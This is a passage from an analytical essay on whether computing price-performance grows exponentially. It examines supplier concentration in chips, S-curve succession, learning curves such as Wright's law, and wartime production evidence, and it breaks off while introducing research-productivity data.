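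A defender of the analogy could treat engineering projects as the molecules, since there are many thousands of them and a large firm's progress is itself an average over its projects. If a firm's units were independent, its volatility would fall with the square root of its size, and a firm 100 times larger than another would be a tenth as volatile. In evidence Gabaix reviews, the volatility of listed American companies falls with about the sixth root of size, so the larger firm would keep nearly half of the smaller one's volatility. Gabaix suspects that even this overstates the effect of size, because small volatile firms are more likely to seek a listing. Projects inside a firm seem to share a good deal of their luck. These data measure the growth of firms, though, and technical progress might average out better than sales do.

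### Granularity

Gabaix's main result concerns economies with millions of firms, where cancellation should be strongest. He sets ρ to zero, so the volatility of the total is σ√H. If a million firms were equal in size and each had a volatility of 12 per cent, the economy's output would vary by 0.012 per cent a year. Actual fluctuations are around 1 per cent, so economists usually conclude that common shocks must be responsible.

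The calculation fails because firms are very unequal. Their sizes roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the number of firms above a given size is inversely proportional to that size. A bigger economy has more firms, but its largest firms are also bigger and keep a substantial share of the total. Volatility therefore falls in proportion to 1/ln N instead of 1/√N, so going from a thousand firms to a million only halves it instead of dividing it by about 32. In simulations with a million firms, Gabaix found a typical √H of 12 per cent under Zipf's law, compared with 0.1 per cent for equal firms. This difference raises the volatility of output from 0.012 to 1.4 per cent.

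He calls this the granular hypothesis, after the large "grains" that do not average out. To test it, he measured how far productivity growth at each of the 100 largest American firms differed from the group's average, weighted the differences by sales, and added them up. The sum accounted for about one-third of the variation in American output growth. He presents this evidence as tentative because the method will attribute a common shock to a large firm if that firm is unusually sensitive to conditions in its industry.

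Later work supports this. Di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) used shocks to large firms to help explain why output is more volatile in small countries and in countries that trade more. *Firms, Destinations and Aggregate Fluctuations* found that links between firms mattered about twice as much as the size of the largest firms. These links make it harder to separate idiosyncratic shocks from common ones, because trouble at one supplier can reach all of its customers.

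### How concentrated the chip industry is

Kurzweil spoke of thousands of companies, but a handful supply most of the parts that limit AI computing. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had 88 per cent of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and China's CXMT had another 9 per cent, according to Counterpoint figures in The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), which uses figures from another research firm, TrendForce, puts the top three's share at 87 per cent.

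The foundry industry, which makes chips for outside customers, is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese firm TSMC had 69 per cent of foundry revenue at the end of 2024, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share*. By the third quarter of 2026 it had 75 per cent, while second-placed Samsung had about 6.4 per cent, as Lahiri reports in *What Is Going on With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*. These figures include older kinds of chip that many factories can make. At the leading edge, where transistors are smallest, TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* names three makers of the newest "2-nanometre" generation: TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

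The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounted for 62.5 per cent of the computing power in AI accelerators (the processors that train and run AI models) that the major designers shipped between April and June 2026, and Google for 25.4 per cent, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google*. These figures are less precise than they look, because in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* most of the ranges that should contain the true figure with 90 per cent probability span about a factor of two. The data also cover only five designers.

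The next table applies the variance formula to these shares, again with σ = 30 per cent. The accelerator calculation splits the remainder equally among Amazon, AMD and Huawei, an assumption that hardly affects the result.

| Market in 2026 | Largest supplier | H | Number of equal firms with the same H | Volatility if ρ = 0 | Volatility if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM revenue, third quarter | Samsung, 38% | 0.28 | 3.6 | 16% | 20% |
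| AI computing power shipped, second quarter | Nvidia, 62.5% | 0.46 | 2.2 | 20% | 23% |
| Foundry revenue, third quarter | TSMC, 75% | 0.57 | 1.7 | 23% | 24% |

Even if all shocks are independent, averaging over so few effective firms removes less than half of a single firm's volatility in DRAM and about a quarter in foundry work.

Shocks to accelerator designers are not independent. Hindustan Times notes that TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors and also supplies Nvidia's rivals, so an earthquake that stopped its factories would hit several designers at once. If this shared dependence raised ρ to 0.5, the volatility would be 25.6 per cent. Splitting the market evenly among 100 designers would then reduce it only to 21.3 per cent, because they would still depend on the same factories.

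### Adding costs and averaging them geometrically

A computer is also a collection of parts that improve at different speeds. Even without shocks, whether their combined cost follows an exponential depends on how one combines them.

In this example, two parts start at $50 each. One part's price falls by 40 per cent a year and the other's by 5 per cent. The table shows the sum of the two prices and an index that combines them as an equally weighted geometric average.

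| Year | Fast-falling part | Slow-falling part | Total cost | Fall in total cost | Geometric index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50.0 | $50.0 | $100.0 | | 100.0 |
| 1 | $30.0 | $47.5 | $77.5 | 22.5% | 75.5 |
| 2 | $18.0 | $45.1 | $63.1 | 18.5% | 57.0 |
| 3 | $10.8 | $42.9 | $53.7 | 15.0% | 43.0 |
| 4 | $6.5 | $40.7 | $47.2 | 12.0% | 32.5 |
| 5 | $3.9 | $38.7 | $42.6 | 9.8% | 24.5 |
| 6 | $2.3 | $36.8 | $39.1 | 8.2% | 18.5 |

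The geometric index falls by 24.5 per cent every year. Its logarithm is Σwᵢ ln cᵢ, where cᵢ is the cost of part i and wᵢ its fixed weight. If each ln cᵢ is a straight line over time with slope μᵢ, the weighted sum is also a straight line, with slope Σwᵢμᵢ, so a geometric index of exponentials with fixed weights is always an exact exponential.

The total cost slows down because its weights change. At any moment the total C changes at the rate

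d(ln C)/dt = Σvᵢμᵢ

where vᵢ is the share of part i in the total cost at that moment. The part that falls fastest soon makes up very little of the bill, and the slow part dominates. Differentiating again gives

d²(ln C)/dt² = Σvᵢ(μᵢ − m)²

where m is the average rate Σvᵢμᵢ. The right-hand side is the variance of the rates across the parts, which cannot be negative. So a falling total always bends towards a slower fall, unless all the parts are improving at the same rate.

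The same mathematics applies to sums of performance, but with the opposite effect on progress. Suppose a buyer spends the same amount each year on two kinds of processor that now deliver equal numbers of operations per second. If one improves by 40 per cent a year and the other by 5 per cent, the total grows by 22.5 per cent in the first year and by 33 per cent in the sixth. A changing mix can therefore bend the curve upward on a logarithmic chart, even though neither kind of processor is improving faster than before.

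The right rule depends on whether buyers can substitute one part for the other. Adding the costs is correct for a buyer who needs exactly one of each part. The geometric average is correct if the parts can be substituted so that performance is √(q₁q₂), where q₁ and q₂ are the quantities of the two parts. The cheapest way to reach a given performance is then to spend equal amounts on both, and the cost per unit of performance is 2√(p₁p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the prices. At $50 each this comes to $100, and it then follows the last column of the table. Such a buyer uses more and more of the part that is getting cheaper and pays $18.50 in year 6 instead of $39.10. Real hardware presumably lies in between. A designer can sometimes use extra memory in place of extra calculation, but a cheaper processor cannot replace a power supply. If buyers cannot substitute, a statistician who keeps the weights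 fixed will draw a straighter line than the one traced by what buyers actually pay.

The shift in weights also weakens the smoothing. In year 0, doubling either part's price adds 50 per cent to the total. By year 6, doubling the fast-falling part's price adds only 6 per cent, while doubling the slow part's price adds 94 per cent. The Herfindahl index of the cost shares rises from 0.50 to 0.89, so the machine is almost as exposed to price shocks as if it had only one part.

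### When buyers can switch

The variance formula assumes that buyers divide their purchases in fixed shares. Suppose three suppliers sell an identical chip for $100, and one raises its price to $130. A buyer who keeps buying equally from all three pays $110 on average, but one who drops the expensive supplier still pays $100. Switching can therefore eliminate the effect of a price shock at one supplier, while averaging only reduces it.

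It works only if the other two suppliers have spare capacity. Suppose all three are at full capacity, an accident at one destroys 10 per cent of the total supply, and a 3 per cent rise in price makes buyers cut their purchases by only 1 per cent. Buyers competing for the remaining chips then push the price up by about 37 per cent before demand matches supply. All three suppliers can charge that price, so one firm's accident becomes a shock common to all of them.

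The memory shortage of 2025–2026 shows how little switching can achieve when capacity is tight. Smaller makers such as Taiwan's Nanya and Winbond supplied older types of DRAM that the large firms were phasing out, but Evertiq reports that contract prices for those types also rose sharply. Some buyers chose lower-capacity modules, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26*. That limits their spending but also gives them less memory, so their price-performance hardly improves.

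New suppliers can help, but slowly. The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that CXMT could have about 15 per cent of the world's DRAM capacity by 2028. CXMT still trails in HBM and in manufacturing yield, the proportion of chips that work. Laila Khawaja of the research firm Gavekal Technologies argues that Chinese makers can affect world prices without flooding foreign markets, because their gains at home already weaken established firms' bargaining power.

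Large customers can also smooth what they pay through long-term agreements. Price ceilings in these agreements cover nearly half of DRAM purchases, according to TrendForce figures reported by Evertiq. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* suggests that such agreements could moderate the industry's well-known price swings. If a contract fixed the price of half of a buyer's memory and the market price doubled, the buyer's average cost would rise by 50 per cent instead of 100. But chips would be just as scarce, and buyers without a contract would have to compete for a smaller remaining supply. The Korean firm KB Securities estimates that Samsung has already sold almost 80 per cent of its memory output for 2027, according to Engadget.

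Switching between accelerators used to be hard because so much AI software was written for Nvidia's chips, but it may be getting easier. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge* describes a JPMorgan report in which a single AI developer said that newer AI models had cut the time needed to get models running on AMD's processors from 6–12 months to three days by doing the engineering. The same report puts Nvidia's share of future computing deals with leading AI developers at 39 per cent, down from more than 80 per cent in 2023–2025. But the investment strategist Anna Wu told Bloomberg, according to Hindustan Times, that Google's chips cannot replace Nvidia's in all cases.

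Easier switching between chip designers would protect AI developers from a design flaw at Nvidia or an increase in its markup. It would protect them much less from problems at TSMC, because a developer that moved from Nvidia to AMD would often be waiting for capacity at the same factories. Samsung and Intel can make leading-edge chips, but Samsung is still working to improve the yield of its 2-nanometre process, and TechInsights describes a general shortage of leading-edge capacity.

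## Can a series of separate technologies add up to one exponential?

Price-performance kept rising after engineers had exhausted the improvements possible with relays, and later with vacuum tubes. Averaging over firms cannot explain this. Kurzweil explains it by a succession of S-curves, in which each new technology takes over as the old one nears its limit. In 2001 he expected Moore's law in the narrow sense to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

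Firms have an economic reason to make these jumps. When an old technology yields smaller and smaller gains, a company can do better by moving its engineers to a newer one that is still improving quickly. But a jump pays off only if complete systems improve along with the chips and the number of users keeps growing. Faster chips are of little use if memory or software slows them down, and chip makers need a growing market to pay for each new factory. Chips, systems and the number of users can each run into their own limits.

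The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

y = K/(1 + e^(−a(t − m)))

Here K is the ceiling, a is the early growth rate and m is the time when y reaches half the ceiling. Well before m, the logarithm of y rises by almost exactly a every year. On a logarithmic chart, the S-curve therefore rises in a straight line, then bends and goes flat. The model assumes exponential growth within each technology and explains only how growth continues from one technology to the next. The formula also comes from the study of populations and of how new products spread. A product stops spreading because nearly everyone has already bought one, but chip technologies level off for other reasons, such as heat, and may not follow the same curve.

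### The slope of the whole chain

Suppose that each technology's ceiling is r times the previous one, and that successors arrive every τ years. After n successions, which take nτ years, the ceiling has risen by a factor of rⁿ. The average slope is

ln(rⁿ)/(nτ) = ln(r)/τ

| Ratio of ceilings, r | Years between successors, τ | Slope | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.115 | 12% | 6.0 years |
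| 100 | 20 | 0.230 | 26% | 3.0 years |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.345 | 41% | 2.0 years |
| 100 | 10 | 0.461 | 58% | 1.5 years |
| 100 | 30 | 0.154 | 17% | 4.5 years |

The model can produce almost any slope, depending on r and τ. It also requires both numbers to stay the same for a century, and doesn't explain why they would. To explain the steady growth in price-performance, one still has to explain why successors arrive at regular intervals and why each is better by the same factor.

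Even a few large, separate jumps can look like a steady exponential on a long chart. Suppose price-performance stays flat for twenty years at a time and then jumps a hundredfold overnight. On a log scale, the best straight-line fit to n equal plateaus has an R² of 1 − 1/n². Five plateaus, covering a century, give an R² of 0.96, even though buyers would have seen no progress in almost every year.

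The actual eras were far from regular. The integrated circuit (about 1958) came only eleven years after the transistor (about 1947), but chip makers still use it nearly seventy years later. By Kurzweil's 2001 formula, about half of the twentieth century's logarithmic gain came after 1965, while integrated circuits were taking over. That is too much progress within one technology to fit a chain of equal steps.

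A successor can also still be behind when the incumbent slows down. The Federal Reserve (2015) reported that the density of leading hard disks grew by 30 per cent a year from 2003 to 2010, but by only about 10 per cent a year afterwards. Flash memory had been improving much faster, yet flash drives still cost more per unit of storage. How long buyers have to wait depends on the size of the gap and the difference in growth rates. If a successor starts with a tenth of the incumbent's price-performance and improves by 60 per cent a year against the incumbent's 10, it takes ln(10)/(ln 1.6 − ln 1.1) = 6.1 years to catch up, and until then the best available price-performance grows by only 10 per cent a year.

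A successful technology can delay its successor. In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls several attempts to organise computers differently, including the Connection Machine, which came out of MIT, and Japan's fifth-generation computer project. All of them failed because ordinary computers improved so quickly that they soon overtook the new designs. *Moore's Law, past and future* similarly argues that CMOS, the standard way of building logic from silicon transistors, has been so successful that it has crowded out alternatives, although it uses several orders of magnitude more energy per operation than the theoretical minimum. This is a problem for Kurzweil's account, which requires a successor to be ready by the time the existing technology reaches its limits.

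### Improvements that arrive at random

Without a timetable, the number of steps matters a great deal. Suppose that improvements arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. If N improvements are expected over a period, the actual number has a standard deviation of √N. When each one adds the same amount s to the logarithm of price-performance, the total gain has a mean of sN and a standard deviation of s√N. Its relative spread is

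s√N/(sN) = 1/√N

The next table divides the same expected gain, a factor of ten billion in a century, into different numbers of steps.

| Expected steps | Improvement per step | Relative spread of the logarithmic gain | Typical error in the final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100-fold | 45% | factor of 30,000 |
| 50 | 58% | 14% | factor of 26 |
| 500 | 4.7% | 4.5% | factor of 2.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.46% | 1.4% | factor of 1.4 |

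With five expected steps, three or seven in a century would not be surprising. Three would make computing a million times cheaper, and seven would make it a hundred trillion times cheaper. So if hardware eras arrived at random, they would not reliably produce a steady line, but hundreds of small engineering advances could. The small steps don't have to be equal. Even if the standard deviation of their sizes is as large as the mean, the relative spread for 500 steps rises only from 4.5 to 6.3 per cent.

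Chips have improved through many small steps. Brooks calculates that halving a component's area requires equipment accurate to dimensions 29 per cent smaller. After 25 such improvements, the equipment works at a scale about 5,800 times finer, and the same area holds 33.5 million times as many components, because the gain applies to both length and width. Engineers could continue for so long because a digital component only has to distinguish on from off, and a smaller one does that just as well. Chip designs also improved. Kurzweil notes that independent innovations, such as better wiring and the overlapping of instructions, multiply each other's effects, so their logarithms add up as the calculation requires. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) also builds its account of progress from individual inventions.

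Small steps do less to smooth the trend when they come in batches. Many advances in a new generation of chips depend on the same equipment, so they tend to arrive together. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and each costs more than $100 million. If 500 advances came in 50 batches of ten, the relative spread would be 14 per cent, the same as for 50 large steps.

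Steps that arrive at random also produce a random walk with drift. Five hundred steps a century is five a year, which gives an annual drift of 0.23 and a volatility of 0.10. That is smooth by the standards of computing, but nothing in the process makes up for a run of bad years. The drift is the arrival rate multiplied by the step size, and the calculation assumes both.

### Why a chain of exponentials bends upward

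If technologies don't level off, the frontier of several exponentials is steeper than an exponential. Suppose three technologies start with price-performances of 100, 10 and 0.1 and improve by 20, 40 and 70 per cent a year. The second overtakes the first in year 15, and the third overtakes the second in year 24. The frontier doubles every 3.8 years at first, then every 2.1 years and finally every 1.3 years.

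When each technology follows a straight line on a logarithmic chart, the frontier gets steeper at every change of leader, because a technology that is behind can overtake the leader only by improving faster. A slower technology appears on the frontier only if it starts out ahead.

The doubling times in Kurzweil's 2001 data could have shortened because newer technologies grew faster than older ones, without any single process speeding up. When a technology levels off, the frontier flattens until a successor arrives, which lengthens doubling times. A long straight line on a logarithmic plot requires the slowing of old technologies to offset the faster growth of new ones, and succession alone does not guarantee that balance.

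### Evidence of faster-than-exponential growth

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested whether progress had been exponential. They used data that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee published in 2006 on the storage, transmission and processing of information. Each of these tasks had two series, one for a physical measure, such as calculations per second, and one for a measure per inflation-adjusted dollar. Five of the six series went back to the nineteenth century. The data ranged from punch cards to optical disks and from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. Each series included only performances that set a new record.

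Their main model was

ln y = (1/λ) ln(1 + λ(α + βt)) + ε

where y is performance, t is time, α and β set the level and pace, and ε is the deviation from the curve. As λ approaches 0, this becomes an ordinary exponential, ln y = α + βt + ε. The doubling time at any moment is

ln 2 × (1 + λ(α + βt))/β

so it changes by λ ln 2 every year. If λ is negative, it shrinks steadily and eventually reaches zero. With λ = −0.03, for example, a doubling time of four years would fall to 1.9 years after a century and to zero after 192 years. At that point the formula gives infinite performance, which is physically impossible, so growth of this kind must break down at some earlier date.

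The estimate of λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series. Nagy and colleagues also fitted a broken exponential (two exponentials joined at a break) and the double exponential that Kurzweil had proposed, and compared the fits with a score that penalises extra parameters. The broken exponential scored better than the main model in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse in four. These differences were too small to decide among the three, so they could reject only the simple exponential.

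That result holds up as a description of the past, but curves that fit the past data about equally well diverge widely when extended into the future. The estimated dates for infinite performance were too uncertain to be meaningful, and Nagy and colleagues warned that a good fit to past data does not reliably predict the future. They also doubted that the broken exponential would forecast well, because a trend that has changed once may change again.

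The result depends partly on how the model treats shocks. The model allows deviations from the trend to be similar in nearby years, but the similarity fades with time. If shocks to technology are permanent, a series with constant drift can curve by chance, and a test that assumes deviations fade may falsely indicate acceleration. The model can partly account for this by making the deviations fade very slowly. Chance is not a very likely explanation for six series all curving the same way, although they share some underlying technologies.

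Nagy and colleagues also proposed a mechanism in which a record-breaking innovation requires many separate advances and is complete only when the last of them is. If the advances are fairly independent, the completion time usually follows one of three standard distributions. The researchers also assumed that the costs of independent technologies add up, which ties cost to the probability that the innovation has arrived by a given date. Cost then falls exponentially under one distribution, more slowly under another and faster under the third. The theory shows how exponential progress might arise from many parts, but it makes the exponential a borderline case and doesn't determine which distribution should apply to computers.

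### The end of regular scaling

The data that Nagy and colleagues used stop shortly after clock speeds stopped rising. Until then, smaller transistors had brought two benefits, as the IBM engineer Robert Dennard had explained in 1974. The power that a transistor uses is proportional to fCV², where f is the clock frequency, C is the capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) and V is the voltage. If engineers shrink every length to 0.71 of its former size, they can also reduce C and V to 0.71 and raise f by a factor of 1.41. The power per transistor becomes

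1.41 × 0.71 × 0.71² ≈ 0.5

Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, so the chip does more work at a higher speed and uses no more power. This stopped working when engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. At a fixed voltage, each transistor uses as much power as before, so a chip with twice as many needs twice the power and gives off twice the heat.

Clock speeds rose from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to about 2 gigahertz in 2000, doubling every 2.2 years, and then levelled off at around 3.5 gigahertz. If they had kept doubling at that pace, a processor in 2026 would run at about 7,000 gigahertz.

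Manufacturers switched to putting several processor cores on a chip. This jump fits the succession argument, but it only partly replaced the old source of growth. If a tenth of a program's work has to run in sequence, 16 cores make it 6.4 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. The computer architect John Hennessy (2020) lists this limit among the reasons the easy gains from multiple cores ended. The limit affects graphics and AI less because most of their calculations can run at the same time.

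Growth in memory capacity also slowed. For twenty years, chip makers quadrupled the capacity of DRAM chips every three years. From 1998 capacity doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled once, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser and Rieber quote.

The AI Impacts data on graphics processors show a marked slowdown in price-performance growth in the 2010s. Growth would have been faster than ever if doubling times had kept shrinking as the fitted curves implied. The acceleration that Nagy and colleagues found may have been real, but on this evidence it did not last.

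Transistor density kept growing for longer than clock speed did. *Moore's Law, past and future* estimates the smallest possible area of a transistor for each generation of chips since 1994. Density doubled every 2.2 years until 2002, then grew a little more slowly until 2009. Manufacturers prolonged the trend for about another decade by replacing flat transistors with upright fins, and by 2020 they were using extreme ultraviolet light to print finer patterns. These changes took place within the era of integrated circuits, and they sustained growth much as Kurzweil's larger shifts between technologies are supposed to. The latest change, to transistors with a gate wrapped all the way around the channel, has not done so, and density has levelled off markedly with TSMC's "2-nanometre" process, N2.

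TSMC's plans up to 2029 show no return to the old pace. The company planned to start volume production of its N2 process in 2025 and of a successor, A14, in 2028. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026), A14 will fit 23 per cent more logic into the same area than N2. At that rate, logic density would double about every ten years. TSMC (2026) announced that the next step, A13, will reduce the area of a design by 6 per cent in 2029, and that an improved version of N2 will add 2 to 3 per cent to logic density in 2028. The company now plans a new process for phones and similar devices every year, so the steps are becoming smaller and more frequent, which can make progress very smooth even when it is slow.

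It may not make transistors cheaper either. The News International's *TSMC, Apple eye 1.4nm chips as costs surge ahead of 2028* gives estimates of $45,000 for an A14 wafer and about $30,000 for a 2-nanometre one. If the wafer price rises by 50 per cent, density rises by 23 per cent and the proportion of working chips stays the same, each logic transistor costs about 22 per cent more. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026) gives a speed gain of 14 per cent for the same power, which would not quite offset the higher cost. But the wafer prices are second-hand estimates, and part of the increase could be a higher markup while chips are scarce. The process can also cut power use by 23 per cent at a given speed, which lowers running costs.

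Most of the recent growth in AI computing has come from sources other than smaller transistors. *Moore's Law, past and future* attributes only a fraction of the improvement in Nvidia's H100 processor to smaller transistors, and much of the rest to more efficient number formats and arithmetic. Manufacturers also join several chips in one package. TSMC already makes packages with 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once, and plans to reach 14 times that area in 2028. Larger packages speed up the movement of data between chips, but buyers still have to pay for the extra silicon.

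Kurzweil's three-dimensional circuits are on the industry's roadmap too. The 2023 edition projects transistors stacked in pairs from 2031, which roughly doubles their density, and later whole layers of circuits stacked on top of one another. But stacking alone doesn't produce exponential growth. Going from one layer to two doubles the number of transistors, but adding a third raises it by only 50 per cent and a fourth by 33 per cent. To keep doubling the number of transistors, manufacturers would have to double the number of layers each time, and price-performance would improve only if each layer also became cheaper to make.

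## Why does the rate of improvement stay roughly steady?

Averaging over firms leaves the slope of the trend unchanged, and a chain of S-curves can produce almost any slope. Other theories explain the rate by how many units the industry has made, how many researchers it employs or how many designs it tries. In each theory, if that number grows by a steady percentage a year, cost falls by a steady percentage a year.

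### Wright's law and Sahal's result

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who later ran American aircraft production during the Second World War, proposed that the cost of building a given aeroplane in a given plant falls as a power of the number built so far. Later researchers applied the same rule to whole industries:

c = B·X^(−w)

Here c is the unit cost, X is cumulative production, B is the cost of the first unit and w is the strength of the effect. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If cost falls by 20 per cent per doubling, then 2^(−w) = 0.8 and w is about 0.32.

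Time does not appear in this formula. It comes in through a result that *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* credits to Devendra Sahal (1979). Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially, so that X = X₀e^(rt). Substituting this into Wright's law gives

c = B·X₀^(−w)·e^(−wrt)

which is an exponential fall with a drift of −wr. If production grows by 60 per cent a year, r = ln 1.6 = 0.47 and wr = 0.15, so cost falls by about 14 per cent a year. With the same w and growth of only 20 per cent a year, it falls by less than 6 per cent.

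The steady rate therefore depends on steady growth in production. If cumulative production is 100 units and the industry keeps making 37.5 units a year, the next doubling takes 2.7 years, the one after it 5.3 and the one after that 10.7. The learning rate stays at a 20 per cent reduction per doubling, but progress slows because each doubling takes longer.

### What accumulation does to a slump

Suppose an industry on the path with 60 per cent growth has made 100 units in total, 37.5 of them in the latest year. It would normally make 60 in the next year. If output instead drops 30 per cent from the latest year's level, to 26.25 units, cumulative production still grows by 26 per cent and cost still falls by 7 per cent. Under Wright's law, a slump only slows the decline in cost, because cumulative production cannot fall.

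The lasting effect depends on how output recovers. The table compares an industry that resumes 60 per cent growth from the lower level with one that returns to its old output path in year 2.

| Year | Growth resumes from the lower level: fall in cost | Cost above the steady path | Output returns to its old path: fall in cost | Cost above the steady path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2% | 7.9% | 7.2% | 7.9% |
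| 2 | 8.8% | 14.5% | 16.6% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 10.3% | 19.5% | 15.6% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 11.4% | 23.2% | 15.0% | 1.7% |

If output never catches up, cost eventually settles about 30 per cent above its old path. Accumulation spreads the shock over many years but doesn't cancel it.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* derives a general formula for this smoothing. If the logarithm of yearly output follows a random walk with drift g and volatility σ, the volatility of cumulative production is roughly

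σ × √tanh(g/2)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that is close to its argument for small values and never exceeds 1. With g = 0.1, cumulative production is only 22 per cent as volatile as yearly output. With g = 0.585, which is the figure for transistors, it is 53 per cent as volatile. Fast-growing industries get less smoothing because the last few years account for most of what they have ever made.

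The same study estimated these quantities for 51 products and technologies. Four of them show the range:

| Product | Volatility of yearly output | Volatility of cumulative production | Volatility of cost | Volatility of cost that Wright's law leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.157 | 0.122 | 0.240 | 0.226 |
| Hard disks | 0.307 | 0.128 | 0.314 | 0.364 |
| Solar modules | 0.202 | 0.133 | 0.153 | 0.145 |
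| Beer | 0.091 | 0.016 | 0.042 | 0.043 |

Accumulation removed more than four-fifths of the volatility in beer production but only about a fifth in transistor production. Transistor costs also didn't move closely with production from year to year. If Wright's law had held exactly, with the estimated w of 0.85, the swings in cumulative production would have given costs a volatility of about 0.10. The actual volatility was 0.24, so most of the yearly variation came from something else. Wright's law may explain why the slope persisted, but it explains the small fluctuations around it poorly.

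The study's forecasting test supports the same conclusion. It fitted Wright's law and a constant exponential trend to six years of data at a time and forecast up to twenty years ahead. The Wright's law forecasts had a large advantage because they used the industry's actual production in those years, but their errors were only slightly smaller. For solar modules, the two methods gave average yearly changes in the logarithm of cost of −0.1209 and −0.1213. Production had grown so steadily that including it added almost nothing to a forecast based on the date alone.

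### Does production lower cost, or does lower cost raise production?

Sahal's result also works in reverse. If cumulative production grows exponentially while cost falls exponentially, plotting one against the other will fit Wright's law exactly, whether or not either causes the other. Falling costs could drive the growth in production, since cheaper products usually sell better.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, explain the problem with a model by Nordhaus. Cost falls both with experience and with time:

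c = B·X^(−w)·e^(−at)

where a is the rate of progress that would occur without any production. Price equals cost, and yearly demand is

Q = D·c^(−η)·e^(dt)

where D sets the scale, η is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent, and d is the growth in demand at a constant price. If everything grows exponentially, a researcher who simply plots cost against cumulative production will measure an exponent of

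(a + wd)/(aη + d)

which equals the true w when a is zero. Suppose that experience has no effect at all, so w = 0. Cost falls by 14 per cent a year because of discoveries made elsewhere, η is 1, and demand would grow by 38 per cent a year at a constant price. Output then grows by 60 per cent a year, and the measured exponent is 0.32. These are exactly the data of the earlier example, with its 20 per cent fall per doubling, although building more units would not save a cent.

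Adding a time trend to the statistical analysis seldom separates the effect of cumulative production from the effect of time. When production grows smoothly and exponentially, the logarithm of cumulative production is nearly a straight line in time, so researchers cannot determine which of the two is responsible for the improvement. They need an industry whose output rose and fell for reasons unrelated to its costs.

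### Evidence from the Second World War

During the Second World War, the American armed forces ordered what the battlefield required, largely regardless of cost. According to an official review of procurement in 1943, "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Output rose rapidly, levelled off and then declined. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 vehicles a month in September 1943 and had fallen sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each vehicle kept falling more or less continuously, which fits an explanation based on cumulative production better than one based on the current rate of output.

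Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets: monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series covering aircraft, ships and vehicles; an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products; and contract price indexes for branches of the War Department. They estimated how changes in cost depended on changes in cumulative production, first without a common time trend and then with one.

| Data | Fall per doubling, no time trend | Fall per doubling, with time trend | Time trend, per month | Share of the cost decline due to the time trend |
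|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 16% | 14% | −2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | −0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | −0.4% | 54% |

In all three, leaving out the time trend overstated the effect of experience. Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and outside progress contributed about equally, or in "roughly similar proportions" according to the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022).

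The evidence that production lowered costs is good, but the even split is only approximate. The contract-price result is fragile. When the researchers allowed each branch its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original value. They also had to guess manufacturers' experience before the war, and other plausible guesses often raised the share attributed to the time trend, to a maximum of about 70 per cent.

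The labour figures held up better in these checks, but labour hours can also fall because a plant installs more machinery. Peter Thompson found in 2001 that this was the main reason productivity rose at the yards that built Liberty ships, the standard wartime cargo vessels. A study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle found that productivity stopped growing when production was scaled down, contrary to Wright's law. Lafond and colleagues did not see that pattern across their larger dataset.

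The economist Ethan Ilzetzki used changes in military strategy to isolate shifts in demand for aircraft. Higher demand raised productivity, mostly in plants that were already short of capacity. These plants improved their methods, contracted work out and reduced absenteeism. He calls this "learning by necessity". If he is right, orders should lower costs less when they go to idle factories than when they go to factories that are already busy. Cumulative production alone does not capture this difference.

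These results are harder to apply to computing. Wartime factories mostly repeated fixed designs, and Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what their study can show about products that go through successive designs. Chips are an extreme case of such products. Lafond and colleagues report that Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow (1994) found that DRAM firms learned a good deal from production in other firms and other countries, but that experience with one generation of chips helped with the next in only two of seven cases. Learning can therefore explain why a particular memory chip gets cheaper while it is on sale, but it explains much less about why a better chip replaces it.

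### Eighteen times as many researchers

The industry has had to do more and more research to produce new generations of chips. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Their method rests on a simple identity:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

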